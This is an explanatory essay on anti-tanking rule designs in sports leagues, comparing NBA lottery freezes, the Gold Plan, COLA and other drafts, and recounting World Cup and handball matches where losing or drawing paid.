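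They therefore compared the rules in a contest small enough to solve completely. Three agents each had an even chance of success in each of six periods, which makes 262,144 possible histories. The best agent won the main prize, and the designer wanted the worst to receive aid. A lottery among all three agents gave the aid to the worst 33% of the time, and a lottery between the two agents who missed the main prize did so 50% of the time.

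Banchio and Munro measured the average error of the freezing rule and the best possible rule, where zero meant that the worst agent always got the aid. As the main prize grew relative to the aid, the error levelled off at about 0.038 for the best possible rule and about 0.067 for the freezing rule. When the main prize was worth only a little more than the aid, the freezing rule did barely better than the equal lotteries because it had to freeze so early.

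Banchio and Munro tested the freezing rule on real results from the NBA's equal lottery of 1985 to 1989. Teams had no reason to lose for a better pick in those years, so they could assume that teams were trying to win. After each game, they simulated the rest of the season and updated the odds. On average, the freezing rule would have given the team that finished last a 38.6% chance of the first pick. The actual lottery gave it 14% from 1985 to 1988 and 11% in 1989. The odds froze when about 45% of the season was over, as early as the 353rd game in 1989 and as late as the 527th in 1985, out of roughly 1,000 games a season.

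In 1987 they froze after 371 games, soon after the Los Angeles Clippers had begun a long losing streak.

| Team, worst first | Wins in 1986–87 | Equal lottery | Freezing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Clippers | 12 | 14% | 59.0% |
| New Jersey Nets | 24 | 14% | 5.1% |
| New York Knicks | 24 | 14% | 6.5% |
| San Antonio Spurs | 28 | 14% | 17.4% |
| Sacramento Kings | 29 | 14% | 7.4% |
| Cleveland Cavaliers | 31 | 14% | 0.9% |
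| Phoenix Suns | 36 | 14% | 0.7% |
| All playoff teams together | – | 0% | 3.0% |

The Spurs had a worse record than the Knicks at the freeze but then recovered. They ended up with more than twice the Knicks' odds despite winning four more games. Freezing the standings early caused this mismatch, though the rule still put 88% of the odds on the four worst teams.

To calculate the 38.6% figure, Banchio and Munro assumed that every club valued the playoffs ten times as much as the first pick and that every remaining game was a coin flip. Both assumptions probably delay the freeze. With coin-flip forecasts, a bad team still appears to have a chance at the playoffs long after its own coaches have given up on reaching them. But a more realistic forecast would also identify the worst team sooner, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

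### A breakpoint announced in advance

A league could use a simpler rule and choose a date, called the breakpoint, before the season starts. The standings on that date set the draft order of the non-playoff teams, while playoff places still depend on the whole season. Kazachkov and Vardi (2020) studied this rule in *On Tanking and Competitive Balance*.

In their example of six teams and three playoff places, the order is B, E, A, F, C, D at the breakpoint and A, B, C, D, E, F at the end, so D, E and F miss the playoffs. D picks first because it had the worst record of the three at the breakpoint, even though it has the best final record. F picks second and E third.

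Kazachkov and Vardi simulated a league of 30 teams with 16 playoff places and 1,305 games. Each team's true rank stayed the same all season. When both sides tried, the better team won about 71% of the time, a rate fitted to NBA results from 2004 to 2018. "Selfish" teams started losing on purpose once they were effectively out of the playoff race, while "moral" teams always tried. Kazachkov and Vardi measured accuracy by counting how many of the 91 possible pairs of non-playoff teams the league ranked in the wrong order.

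| When the league sets the draft order | Games lost on purpose, if half the teams are selfish | Pairs in the wrong order, if no team is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| After five-sixths of the season | About 29 | 19 to 20 |
| After seven-eighths | About 43 | 19 to 20 |
| At the end | About 100 | About 17 |

If every team is honest, ranking teams at an earlier breakpoint puts two or three more pairs of teams in the wrong order, because it ignores useful results from later games. But when between 8 and 23 of the 30 teams were selfish, the order at the breakpoint was more accurate than the order at the end of the season. Most teams drop out of the playoff race late, so deliberate losses are concentrated in the final weeks and distort the standings. A selfish team could improve its draft position by about two and a half places compared with an honest one. With 8 to 23 selfish teams, even a league that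 cared only about identifying the weakest teams would do better to ignore the last few weeks.

A team can still have a reason to lose after the breakpoint. Suppose team X was above team Y at the breakpoint, but X has since dropped out of the race while Y has recovered and could still reach the playoffs. If X loses to Y, Y may take a playoff place from a team that was above X at the breakpoint. Y then leaves the draft order, and X picks one place earlier. Kazachkov and Vardi found that the conditions for this arose in only four or five games a season, and they left those games out of their totals.

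A more serious limitation is that selfish teams in the simulation never lose on purpose before they are effectively eliminated. Kazachkov and Vardi also leave out clubs that give up on a whole season. The fall from 100 deliberate defeats to 29 therefore depends on the assumption that no club responds to an earlier breakpoint by starting to lose earlier, and the main worry about the idea in practice is that clubs would do this.

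### Whether teams would just lose earlier

The NBA considered freezing the lottery odds before it settled on the 3-2-1 lottery. TheScore's *NBA plans to make anti-tanking rule changes next season* reports that the league discussed several ideas with general managers early in 2026, including a freeze at the February trade deadline or later. TSN reports that the league had dropped the freeze by the time it presented detailed concepts to the owners. Munro said in Scientific American's *Tanking is ruining NBA basketball. Can math save it?* that league officials feared teams might start tanking from the beginning of the season.

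*Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* similarly objects that an announced cutoff simply moves tanking to earlier in the year. That seems only partly right, because although some tanking would move earlier, some would probably disappear. An executive quoted by Bleacher Report said that clubs realise after about 20 games that they have got things wrong, and begin to decide in mid-December whether to improve or get worse. A club that gives up then can improve its odds by losing for about four months if the lottery is based on final standings, but for only seven or eight weeks if the odds freeze in early February. To make up the difference, it would have to give up before it knew how good its team was.

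Benesh (2026), in *Reducing the Incentive to Tank*, suggests a cutoff that nobody can know in advance. After the season, the league would work out when each lottery team had fallen out of reach of sixth place in its conference, the last position that guarantees a playoff spot. It would then rank the teams by how many games they won after that date. In 2023–24 the sixth-placed team in the West, New Orleans, lost 33 games, so Portland's date was the day of its 34th defeat, 2 February. If New Orleans had won its last game, on 14 April, Portland's date would have been 28 January. So whether Portland should have wanted to win on 29 January depended on a game eleven weeks later.

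The uncertainty is limited, though, because sixth-placed teams have lost between 28 and 41 games in full seasons since 2000. Benesh accepts that a team set on a high pick should still lose until about its 29th defeat and try to win after its 42nd, so hiding the date discourages deliberate losing in the middle of the season but not at the start.

Banchio and Munro's own rule avoids this problem. The league uses results to decide when to stop adjusting the odds, and it stops before any team can gain by losing. But this works only if every team has a reason to try on the opening night.

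### Teams that have given up before the first game

*Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* argues that in most seasons some teams rate their chances so low that they have an incentive to tank from the start. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a team has a 30% chance of winning each game and 41 wins out of 82 would be enough for the playoffs. This is a generous assumption, since Sacramento and Golden State both missed the playoffs with 46 wins in 2023–24. The team's chance of winning at least 41 games is about 0.012%, and winning the first game rather than losing it raises that chance by about 0.012 percentage points. If losing that game added one percentage point to the team's lottery odds, the playoffs would have to be worth nearly 90 times as much as the pick for the team to have a reason to win it.

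A league with an accurate forecast would therefore have to freeze every team's odds before the season began, because one team failing the check is enough to freeze them all. Banchio and Munro's NBA estimate does not show this problem because their coin-flip forecast treats all teams as equal on opening night. Freezing only the hopeless team's odds might work better, but Banchio and Munro did not test that version.

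If the odds freeze before the first game, the lottery depends entirely on forecasts of which teams will be bad. In *Trade the pick*, Zytnick recommends something similar, with help for weak teams based on expected performance instead of results. Zytnick also proves that a league can remove the incentive to tank during a season only by basing that help on information that the season's results cannot affect. This seems to contradict the freezing rule, which does use results, probably because Banchio and Munro assume that every team places some minimum value on the playoffs relative to the pick. Without that minimum, or with a team that has no realistic hope of the playoffs, any rule that gives better odds for early defeats will reward some team for losing.

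A team may also try less hard from the start of a season if it expects its owner to welcome defeats later. In *Tanking from the Start*, Ahmed models an employer who may stop caring about results after an early failure. The more likely the employer is to stop caring, the less effort the worker makes beforehand. Ahmed applies the model to the NFL draft.

### What the league would need to know

The freezing date also depends on how much each club values the playoffs and the pick, and a league cannot observe those values. Banchio and Munro reduce this problem by requiring only a minimum value for the playoffs and a maximum value for the pick that the league believes hold for every club. If the league sets the ratio of playoff value to pick value too high, some clubs will gain by losing before the freeze. If it sets the ratio too low, the odds freeze early and weak teams get little extra help.

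Banchio and Munro's ratio of ten looks hard to defend for the modern NBA, where a first pick may be worth more to some clubs than a playoff place. If that is true of even one club, the league has to work with a ratio below one, outside the range in which they guarantee that their rule works. The right ratio also changes with each draft class. The league could ask the clubs how much they want to reach the playoffs, but a club that would benefit from a later freeze has an incentive to exaggerate.

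Fans would also have trouble following the rule, as Benesh and *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* both point out. They could not tell from the standings why the odds had frozen after game 371 and not game 400. A fixed breakpoint is much easier to explain, and the league can choose one without knowing how much any club values a draft pick. But it gives up the guarantee that no team gains by losing before the breakpoint.

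## Draft systems designed so that losing never pays

The impossibility theorem applies only to a league that ranks teams by one season's final standings. Designers have therefore proposed drafts that use other information, such as two seasons of results, wins late in the season or decades of playoff history, and the simplest proposal uses no results.

### The wheel

In 2013 the NBA considered replacing the lottery with a fixed rotation called the wheel, designed by Mike Zarren of the Boston Celtics. Over 30 years, each of the 30 teams would get every first-round pick position exactly once, in an order known from the start. According to Sports Business Daily's *NBA Considers Eliminating Draft Lottery In Favor Of Tanking-Proof System* (2013), every team would get a top-six pick once every five years and a top-12 pick at least once every four.

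Clubs no longer gain by losing, because no result affects the draft. In the incentive condition, d(L) and d(W) are equal before every game, so the right-hand side is zero however much a club values the pick. The league would not have to estimate what clubs want, which the freezing rule would require. Clubs would also have no use for a pick protection like the one Dallas had, since they would know years ahead which pick they were trading.

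The plan could leave a bad team without a high pick for years. Zach Lowe, who reported on it for Grantland, described a terrible team that has just wasted the second pick and will pick 29th, 20th and 17th in the next three drafts. Lowe also defended the plan, arguing that general managers use the promise of a high pick to excuse years of losing, and that fewer teams might become so bad without that excuse. That is plausible, but no league has tried the plan.

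Players could also exploit the wheel. CBS Sports mentions the worry that a star college player could see which team would pick first each year and enter the draft only when a glamorous club was next. Zarren's later versions put teams into random groups. *Worth a Spin* (Sports Illustrated, 2015) describes a ten-year version in which each group of three teams receives a different range of three picks every year, assigned at random within the group. A prospect could then narrow the first pick down only to three teams. The drawback is that a team could go through a whole cycle without picking first.

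### Two seasons instead of one

Since 2015, the WNBA has based its lottery odds on teams' combined records over two seasons, as Fox Sports' *WNBA draft lottery based on 2-year record* (2015) reported. This measures lasting weakness better, because one season of bad injuries counts for less. But it still rewards losing, and it now rewards playoff teams for losing too.

Seattle had the worst record in the WNBA in 2026, with 8 wins and 36 defeats, but Brown (2026), in *Will the Storm Have Lottery Luck?*, complained that three teams had better odds in that November's draft lottery. The odds depended on two-year records, and Seattle had reached the playoffs in 2025. Its combined record of 31–57 gave it a 9.3% chance of the first pick, while Chicago's 26–62 gave it a 16.1% chance, according to Moralde (2026) in *WNBA Draft Lottery to take place on Nov. 15*. If Seattle had lost six more games in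 2025, it would have had Chicago's odds. Toronto, a new team with only one season to count, won the drawing, according to Yardbarker's *Toronto Tempo win 2027 WNBA Draft Lottery, earn No. 1 pick* (2026).

One defeat changes a two-year record half as much as it would change a one-year record, but it counts in two drafts. The total reward for losing is therefore about the same for a club that expects to miss the playoffs in both years. The rule reduces the incentive to lose only for clubs that care about one draft at a time, and it doesn't eliminate it even for them.

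The two-year rule can also keep helping a team that has already received the first pick. Dallas picked first in 2025 and took Paige Bueckers, who became rookie of the year. The next lottery still counted the bad season before Bueckers arrived, so Dallas had a 42% chance of picking first again, and it won the pick. Las Vegas and Indiana have also had consecutive first picks under the rule, according to the list in CBS Sports' *2026 WNBA Draft Lottery*.

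### Auctions with credits

A league could give teams credits to bid on draft picks instead of assigning each team a place in the draft order. The economists Arup Sen and Timothy Bond suggested this for the NBA in 2013. The weakest teams would receive the most credits, and unspent credits would carry over to the next season. Johnson notes in *Fixing the NBA Draft* that the plan would reduce the incentive to lose but not quite remove it.

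Silver Bulletin's *Our radical plan to replace the NBA draft* describes one such system in detail. Each team receives between 25 and 100 credits a year according to its finish, and the three worst teams each receive 100. Teams bid secretly on one player at a time, no bid may exceed 100, and a lottery settles ties. An average first pick would be worth about 140 credits, so several teams would usually bid the maximum for the best player, and the worst team could not be sure of getting him.

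Teams still gain by losing under these rules. The allocation rises by an average of about 2.6 credits for each place a team drops. If the first pick is worth $50 million, or 140 credits, a credit is worth about $360,000 and dropping one place is worth about $900,000. Silver Bulletin accepts this and adds penalties. The league would fine teams credits for tanking, and would take a fifth of the yearly allocation from any team that had missed both the playoffs and the play-in for more than three years in a row.

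The auction solves the problem of traded picks with conditions. Clubs would trade credits, so no club would lose a whole pick by winning one game too many, which is what Dallas feared. But whether a club benefits from losing depends on how the league hands out the credits, and an auction works with any method, including the COLA rule described below.

### The Gold Plan

Adam Gold's plan, first proposed for men's hockey, bases the draft order on teams' results after they are mathematically eliminated from the playoffs. The team with the most points after its elimination picks first. Weak teams get some help because they are usually eliminated earlier and have more games in which to collect points.

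The Professional Women's Hockey League (PWHL) adopted the Gold Plan in its first season. Under the rules in the league's *2026 Draft Order of Selection (Gold Plan) Standings* (2026), a team eliminated from playoff contention earns three draft points for a regulation win, two for an overtime or shootout win, and one for an overtime or shootout loss.

For two years, no other team competed with New York for the first pick. New York fell out of the playoff race in 2024 with three of its 24 games left (Kennedy, 2025), and in both seasons it was the only team eliminated before the final game (The IX Sports, 2026). It finished last and picked first each time, as it would have if the league had given the worst team the first pick.

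The first real race for the first pick came in April 2026. Seattle was eliminated with three games left and Vancouver with two. Vancouver won both of its games, one in overtime, while Seattle won one and lost two in overtime. Both teams earned five points, and Vancouver took the first pick because it had an overtime win. Both had a strong reason to win in the last week of the season despite being eliminated, as Gold intended.

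The pick still went to Vancouver, even though it finished above both New York and Seattle, which finished last. New York had a worse record than Vancouver but was still in the playoff race on the day Vancouver dropped out, so its results did not yet count toward the pick. When a team drops out depends on the schedule and other teams' results as well as its own quality.

A league can give eliminated teams a reason to win without giving their opponents one. Minnesota, already preparing for the playoffs, faced Vancouver with a goaltender who had not played a game in four years. Montreal rested its record-breaking goaltender, Ann-Renée Desbiens, against Vancouver, but used her against Seattle a few days later because it needed to win to finish first. The Hockey News' *We may have just witnessed the Gold Plan's minor downsides* calls such lineup choices the real threat to the plan, though it judges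 the plan a success overall.

The larger weakness is in the period before a team is eliminated, when a win earns no draft points and may delay the date from which points count. *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* therefore treats the plan as tank-proof only if every team tries its hardest until it is mathematically eliminated. That is a modest assumption in a league where four of the eight teams reach the playoffs and most stay in the race until the last week. It is much less safe in the NBA. In 2023–24, by the count in Benesh, Portland was not mathematically eliminated until 11 March, after 64 of its 82 games. A club in that position that had given up in December could have gained by losing for three months.

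### When nobody knows the date

Benesh's Ex Post Gold Plan addresses this problem by setting the date only after the season, based on the sixth-placed team's defeats. Under this plan, Portland's date would have moved from 11 March to 2 February, and six wins would have counted instead of three.

Benesh also applied the rule to past seasons. In 2024–25, Utah would have dropped six places in the draft order and Philadelphia nine. Both clubs were widely accused of tanking. Toronto, with 30 wins, would have ranked first. The clubs were playing under different rules, so these figures show how the measure ranks teams but don't predict how teams would behave under it.

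The measure can rank a better team above a much worse one. In the same 2023–24 figures, Houston won half its games and had 16 wins after its date, more than any other lottery team, while Detroit, with 14 wins all season, had 11. Benesh accepts that very bad teams would find it harder to rise, and that an excellent team with injuries early in the season could win the first pick. The suggested remedies are to guarantee the worst team a top-five pick and to set the date by a lower-placed team, such as the tenth. But guaranteeing a top-five pick to the team with the most defeats would reward losing again.

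### COLA

Timothy Highley, Tannah Duncan and Ilia Volkov, of La Salle University, designed the Carry-Over Lottery Allocation, or COLA, to help weak teams without looking at how many games they lose. Their paper, *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation*, judges a team by its playoff history over many years. The standard version works as follows:

1. Every team that misses the playoffs receives 1,000 lottery tickets, whatever its record.
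2. Those teams enter a lottery for the first four picks with all the tickets they hold, including tickets from earlier years.
3. The team that wins the first pick loses all its tickets. The second pick costs a team 75% of them, the third 50% and the fourth 25%.
4. The champion also loses all its tickets. The beaten finalist loses 75%, a team that goes out in the conference finals 50%, and one that goes out in the second round 25%.
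5. A team that loses in the first round keeps its tickets but does not enter that year's lottery.

An imaginary team that starts with no tickets might have these seven seasons:

| Season | Result | Tickets in the lottery | Pick won | Tickets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misses the playoffs | 1,000 | None in the top four | 1,000 |
| 2 | Misses the playoffs | 2,000 | Third | 1,000 |
| 3 | Misses the playoffs | 2,000 | None in the top four | 2,000 |
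| 4 | Loses in the first round | – | – | 2,000 |
| 5 | Misses the playoffs | 3,000 | None in the top four | 3,000 |
| 6 | Loses in the second round | – | – | 2,250 |
| 7 | Misses the playoffs | 3,250 | First | 0 |

In season 5 the team would have 3,000 tickets whether it had won 15 games or 40. Once it is out of the playoff race, losing more games doesn't improve its chances in the lottery.

The rule also deals with teams that give up before the first game, which caused so much trouble for the freezing rule. A team enters the lottery only by missing the playoffs, so any win that raises its chance of the playoffs lowers its chance of the lottery by the same amount. Write T for what a place in the lottery is worth to it, including the 1,000 extra tickets. The incentive condition becomes:

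**(p(W) − p(L)) × V ≥ (p(W) − p(L)) × T, or V ≥ T**

The probabilities cancel, so even a team with almost no chance of making the playoffs does best by trying to win, as long as it prefers the playoffs to the lottery.

To see which teams the rule would help, Highley and colleagues recalculated every team's tickets from 1999 onwards and compared the resulting odds with the actual 2025 odds.

| Team | Record in 2024–25 | Tickets | Chance of the first pick under COLA | Actual chance |
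|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento | 40–42 | 7,109 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| Chicago | 39–43 | 7,000 | 14.2% | 1.8% |
| Brooklyn | 26–56 | 6,226 | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| Utah | 17–65 | 5,018 | 10.1% | 14.0% |
| Charlotte | 19–63 | 3,612 | 7.3% | 14.0% |
| Washington | 18–64 | 2,543 | 5.1% | 14.0% |
| Philadelphia | 24–58 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 10.5% |

Sacramento had not won a playoff series in 20 years and had won little in the lottery. Washington was a much worse team that season but had fewer tickets because it had picked second the year before. COLA favors clubs with a long record of failure and bad luck, so a club that collapses suddenly has to wait. This aim differs from helping the team that is worst now, though some people would call it fairer.

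### COLA's five assumptions

Highley and colleagues list what must be true for COLA to be incentive-compatible, and say which parts they doubt.

| Assumption | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| During the season, a club wants above all to reach the playoffs, then to gain from the lottery, then to win for pride or publicity | Usually true, but may fail when the draft class is strong |
| In the playoffs, a club wants above all to advance | No known exceptions, with the same risk in strong years |
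| The 5th to 14th picks differ too little to matter | True in the past |
| No club will lose in order to change which other teams enter the lottery | Reasonable, because the gain is tiny |
| No club has traded away a pick with protections | False |

The last one fails because clubs do make such trades, as Dallas did. COLA would honour existing protections and restrict new ones, so some clubs would still have a reason to lose until the old trades ran out.

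The assumption about the 5th to 14th picks also looks weak. If the league assigns those picks by the current standings, a club that loses all spring can climb several places, so it isn't enough to argue that nobody tanks to move from 13th to 12th. Silver Bulletin estimates that the first pick is worth only about twice the seventh, which suggests that the middle of the lottery has real value. The league could fix this by drawing for those picks too or by assigning them according to tickets held.

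The design then depends on clubs preferring to reach the playoffs. Hoops Rumors' *Latest lottery wheel* (2014) cites Lowe's report that a growing number of owners and general managers had winning titles as their only goal. To such a club, a first-round defeat is worth very little. If the first pick is worth $50 million, Sacramento's 14.4% chance in 2025 was worth $7.2 million. Including the other three picks and the extra tickets would raise that figure, while including the tickets that Sacramento would use up by winning would lower it. The teams that COLA helps most therefore have the most to gain from missing the playoffs, and Sacramento, with 40 wins, was close enough to qualifying to have a choice.

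### The loophole in traded picks

Clubs trade draft picks constantly, so COLA needs a rule for which club loses tickets when a traded pick wins the lottery. Highley and colleagues found a way to exploit the natural rule, which takes tickets from the club that holds the pick because that club gets the player. A club with 7,000 tickets could trade away its pick every year and get a lot in return. When the pick won, the club that had acquired it would lose tickets, while the original club would keep all 7,000 and add another 1,000 for missing the playoffs. It could repeat this indefinitely, and its pick would keep getting more valuable.

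Taking tickets from both clubs would close the loophole, but the seller would then lose years of accumulated tickets for whatever it got in the trade. A general manager worried about being fired might accept that too easily. The NBA already limits such deals with the Stepien rule, which stops a club from trading its first-round picks in consecutive years.

Under the final, stricter rule, a club can never win the lottery with a pick acquired from another team. A pick traded without protection stays out of the lottery and falls fifth or later. A pick protected for the first four places enters the lottery but returns to the original club if it wins. The league would ban all other protections. This removes the exploit and keeps top picks away from clubs like Houston that collect weak teams' picks. But traded picks lose much of their value, and a weak team could no longer sell a chance at the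 first pick to raise money for rebuilding.

Because tickets carry over, a team with many of them might not want to win the lottery in a year with poor prospects, since it would lose them for an ordinary player. COLA lets a team sit out the lottery by giving up 2,000 tickets.

### Asking journalists when teams would rather miss the playoffs

When an exceptional prospect is available, some good teams might prefer the lottery to the playoffs. The league could prevent this by also letting teams that lose in the first round of the playoffs, or in later rounds, enter the lottery. But doing so every year would help teams that don't need it, so the league has to know in which years it is necessary.

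Highley and colleagues suggest that the league ask journalists and analysts before each season how far it must extend the lottery to prevent tanking. It can't ask the clubs, because those that expect to reach the playoffs would say tanking was rife to get into the lottery, and those that expect to miss them would deny it. Each respondent chooses from six options that range from "no change" to "every team, including the champion". The league then extends the lottery to the furthest point that at least half of the respondents support. If 30% say no change, 30% say first-round losers and 40% say second-round losers, then 70% want to include at least the first-round losers but only 40% want to go further, so the league stops at first-round losers.

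The survey uses a method called the Bayesian truth serum to encourage honest answers that nobody can check. Besides answering, each respondent predicts what share of the others will choose each option. Half of the payment depends on the accuracy of that prediction. The other half rewards a respondent for giving the same answer as a colleague, and is larger if the colleague expected few people to give it. A match scores 1 divided by the share the colleague predicted, so it scores 5 if the colleague predicted 20% and about 1.7 if the colleague predicted 60%.

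This helps because people with an unusual opinion tend to think it more common than others do. Suppose an analyst favours including second-round losers and thinks 20% of colleagues agree, while those colleagues predict only 10%. The analyst can expect to score 0.2 ÷ 0.1, or 2, by giving that opinion. If the analyst expects 60% to say "no change" and they predict 65%, saying "no change" scores only about 0.9.

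Honesty is an equilibrium under this scheme, meaning it is each person's best choice if the others are honest too. Other equilibria may exist in which everyone gives a convenient answer. To discourage them, the league would publish each vote with its reasons and exclude people who answered in bad faith. The paper assumes that analysts have almost no outside reason to lie, which seems optimistic for a reporter who covers one club and depends on its cooperation. The survey also takes place before the season, and a teenage prospect can become much more exciting by January.

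### Simulations

Highley and colleagues simulated a 30-team league to see whether COLA would leave any team stuck at the bottom. Teams lost 5% to 15% of their strength each year and regained some through the draft. Over 1,000 seasons, every team's average pick was around 15th. In 50 further runs of 100 seasons each, no team missed the playoffs more than ten years in a row.

These results are reassuring but not surprising. The simulated clubs all follow the same rules and have equally good managers, so they should come out roughly equal over a thousand seasons. None of them loses on purpose, so the simulation doesn't test whether COLA stops tanking.

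The simulation is more useful for judging the assumption about changing who enters the lottery. A team already out of the playoff race could deliberately lose to a rival with many tickets, hoping to move that rival into the playoffs and out of the lottery. The average lottery contained 43,410 tickets, and the team with the most held 6,015, a 13.9% chance. Replacing a rival in the lottery with a team holding 1,805 fewer tickets would raise that chance to 14.5%. The largest possible gain in 1,000 simulated seasons was three percentage points. Few clubs would throw a game for a fraction of a percentage point, especially as the plan also depends on the results of several other games.

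A separate project, *COLA Pareto Frontier Viewer*, compared 48 related designs. A version that limits how many tickets a team can hold did better than both standard COLA and the NBA's 3-2-1 lottery on all three of its measures. One measure, how much a team could gain by manipulating its results, fell from 28.6% under the NBA's old rules to 1.4%. Another, the longest gap between a team's appearances in the conference finals, fell only from 28.5 years to 28, but each run lasted 30 seasons, so that measure had almost no room to show a difference. The simulated teams' strengths did not come from NBA data.

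### The proof and what it takes for granted

The appendix to *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* proves that an incentive-compatible draft can also give the worst team the best odds. The standard version doesn't guarantee this, because it also favours unlucky teams. A team that wins a high pick loses tickets, so the worst team may have lower odds than a better team that has had less luck in the lottery. The proof therefore covers a simpler variant called Diet COLA:

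- A team that doesn't win a playoff series enters the lottery and gains one ticket for the following year.
- A team that wins a series loses all its tickets.
- The league draws for all 22 places, one for each team without a series win, and bans trades of picks.

The worst team is defined as the one that has gone longest without winning a series. It always has the most tickets, and so the best odds.

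To show that losing never pays, the proof assumes that clubs value a series win (s) more than any draft pick, and any pick more than a single regular-season win (g). Each team ends the year with either a series win or a place in the lottery, worth d. If winning a game raises its chance of a series win by x, it lowers its chance of the lottery by x. The gain from winning is therefore:

**x × (s − d) + g**

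The gain is positive because s is larger than d. After a team has dropped out, x is zero and the gain is g, which is still positive, so the team tries to win.

The algebra is sound, but it covers only one season at a time. A team that wins a series gives up this year's lottery and every ticket it has saved. Suppose a team has ten tickets, the other teams have 60 in total, and only the first pick matters, at $50 million. The team has a one in seven chance of getting that pick this year, worth about $7 million. Suppose also that it expects to win no other series for seven years, while the others' total stays at 60. Winning now would then lose it about another $50 million in chances at the first pick over those years. If a series win were worth $52 million, the proof's assumption would hold, but a patient club would still do better to lose.

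Few clubs plan like that, and most owners would take the series win. But the example shows how much the result depends on what we assume clubs want. Such a guarantee has the form "if teams value these things in this order, none of them gains by losing". Mathematicians can check the reasoning, but the league has to judge whether the condition is true of thirty owners, some of whom care mostly about ticket sales this year and others about a title in five years. The wheel requires the fewest assumptions about owners because it rewards nothing they do. Every design that gives more help to weak teams relies on a further assumption about what clubs value or how far ahead they look.

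### Why leagues seldom adopt these designs

NBA owners turned down the 30-year wheel in 2014, according to Sports Illustrated. They also voted against a milder plan to move some of the lottery odds from the worst teams to better ones, as NBC Sports' *Re-inventing the Wheel* reported. Owners have good reason to hesitate, because any club may one day be terrible and the lottery works as a kind of insurance. The draft also gives fans something to look forward to during a bad season, which helps to sell tickets.

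Each owner can also calculate what their club would lose under a new rule. Under COLA, Washington's chance at the first pick in 2025 would have been 8.9 percentage points lower, and Philadelphia's 8.5 points lower. Clubs that have lost for several seasons to improve their draft position would see the rule change just before they benefited. Others have traded picks as far ahead as 2032, and Silver Bulletin concedes that moving to an auction would mean either waiting for those trades to run out or converting each one into credits. *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* rejects auctions for the NBA largely because league officials have resisted them, and rules out promotion and relegation, which European football uses, for a similar reason.

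These systems are easiest to adopt where nobody has a stake in the old rule. The computer game Basketball GM now offers COLA. Its developer replaced the survey with a fixed cutoff that always lets first-round losers into the lottery, according to ZenGM's *New anti-tanking draft type*. The PWHL could choose the Gold Plan because it was a new league whose clubs had no earlier picks to protect.

Even the PWHL has applied the plan only in part. Under its published rules, draft points would settle the order of all the non-playoff teams, but the league could change everything after the first pick if it expanded. On 15 June 2026, two days before the draft, the league announced that four new teams would pick third to sixth (PWHL, 2026). New York, which expected to pick third, fell to seventh. It had already negotiated with free agents on that basis, according to The Hockey News' *No team was hurt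 more by the PWHL's draft order surprise* (2026). Draft points can motivate an eliminated team only if it believes the league will honour them, and after 2026 PWHL clubs can be sure of that only for the first pick.

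## Football and badminton tournaments where losing or drawing pays

A team at a World Cup or Olympic tournament can gain by losing or drawing, even though there is no draft to reward it the following year. The result may decide which opponent it meets next or which other teams advance with it. After notorious matches in 1982, 1994 and 2012, organisers changed their rules, and some changes have worked much better than others.

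### West Germany against Austria, 1982

At the 1982 World Cup, two teams advanced from each group of four. A win earned two points, and goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) separated teams with equal points. Algeria played its last group match the day before West Germany played Austria in Gijón, so the two European teams knew exactly which results they needed.

| Team | Before the match | If West Germany wins 1–0 | If West Germany wins 3–0 |
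|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 4 points, +3 | 4 points, +2 | 4 points, 0, with 3 goals scored |
| Algeria | 4 points, 0 | 4 points, 0 | 4 points, 0, with 5 goals scored |
| West Germany | 2 points, +2 | 4 points, +3 | 4 points, +5 |

A West German win by one or two goals sent both West Germany and Austria through and eliminated Algeria. Any other result would have eliminated one of the two. West Germany scored after ten minutes, and the teams made few serious attacks in the remaining 80 (Csató, 2020, *When neither team wants to win*). Algeria protested to FIFA without success (Skretta, 2026, *Austria, Algeria both advance at World Cup with stunning 3-3 draw*).

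Many fans believed the teams had agreed on the result beforehand. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016) note in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* that nobody formally investigated. The teams may not have needed an agreement, because both were going through at 1–0 and either could put that at risk by attacking and leaving gaps in defence. Csató does not count the match as a failure of the rules in the strict sense, because scoring another goal would not have made either team worse off.

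The last two matches in each World Cup group now kick off at the same time. This would have mattered in 1982, when Algeria led Chile 3–0 at half-time before winning 3–2. At 3–0, Algeria's goal difference was +2, the same as Austria's would be after a 1–0 defeat to West Germany, and Algeria had scored more goals. If the two matches had been played at the same time, Austria would have faced elimination until about the hour mark, and its players would have had to attack.

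Playing matches simultaneously stops teams from knowing the other result in advance, but it doesn't help when one result suits a team whatever happens elsewhere. Csató found such a case at the 2014 European handball championship, where three of the four teams in each group advanced and carried over their results against one another. Poland had lost to Serbia and had to beat Russia to stay in the tournament. It was better off advancing with Russia than with Serbia, because it would carry over a win instead of a defeat. Serbia could take Russia's place if Poland won by four goals or more, so Poland had a reason to win by fewer.

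Poland led by five goals with eight minutes left and won by two. Serbia lost its match later that evening and was eliminated. The score does not prove that Poland eased off, since teams often lose leads. But Poland had no reason to win by more than three, whatever Serbia did, so starting both matches at the same time would not have changed its incentive. Csató proposes carrying over half of all the points from the first stage, including those won against eliminated teams, so that a team no longer cares which opponents advance with it.

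### Austria against Algeria, 2026

FIFA first planned groups of three for the 2026 World Cup. One team in each group would have finished before the other two met, leaving those two in the same position as West Germany and Austria. In 2023 FIFA chose twelve groups of four instead, so the last matches in a group could still start together. But the first knockout round needed 32 teams, and the top two from each group made only 24. The eight best third-placed teams filled the remaining places, so teams in the last groups to finish knew the results of third-placed teams in the earlier groups.

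Austria and Algeria each had three points when they met in the last round of Group J at the World Cup on 27 June 2026. A draw would send both to the next round, as Pardon (2026) explains in *Coupe du Monde 2026*. Iran, third in another group, would advance if either Austria or Algeria won.

Algeria had a further reason not to win. A win would have lifted it to second place in the group and a match against Spain, the European champions. Finishing third gave it a potentially easier match against Switzerland, according to AsiaOne's *Austria and Algeria draw 3-3 at World Cup* (2026).

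Both teams played to win for an hour and reached 2–2. According to Pardon, after the drinks break in the second half they passed the ball around for long spells without trying to attack. Then Riyad Mahrez scored for Algeria in the third minute of stoppage time, which put Austria on the verge of elimination. Sasa Kalajdzic equalised three minutes later, so both teams advanced and Iran was eliminated.

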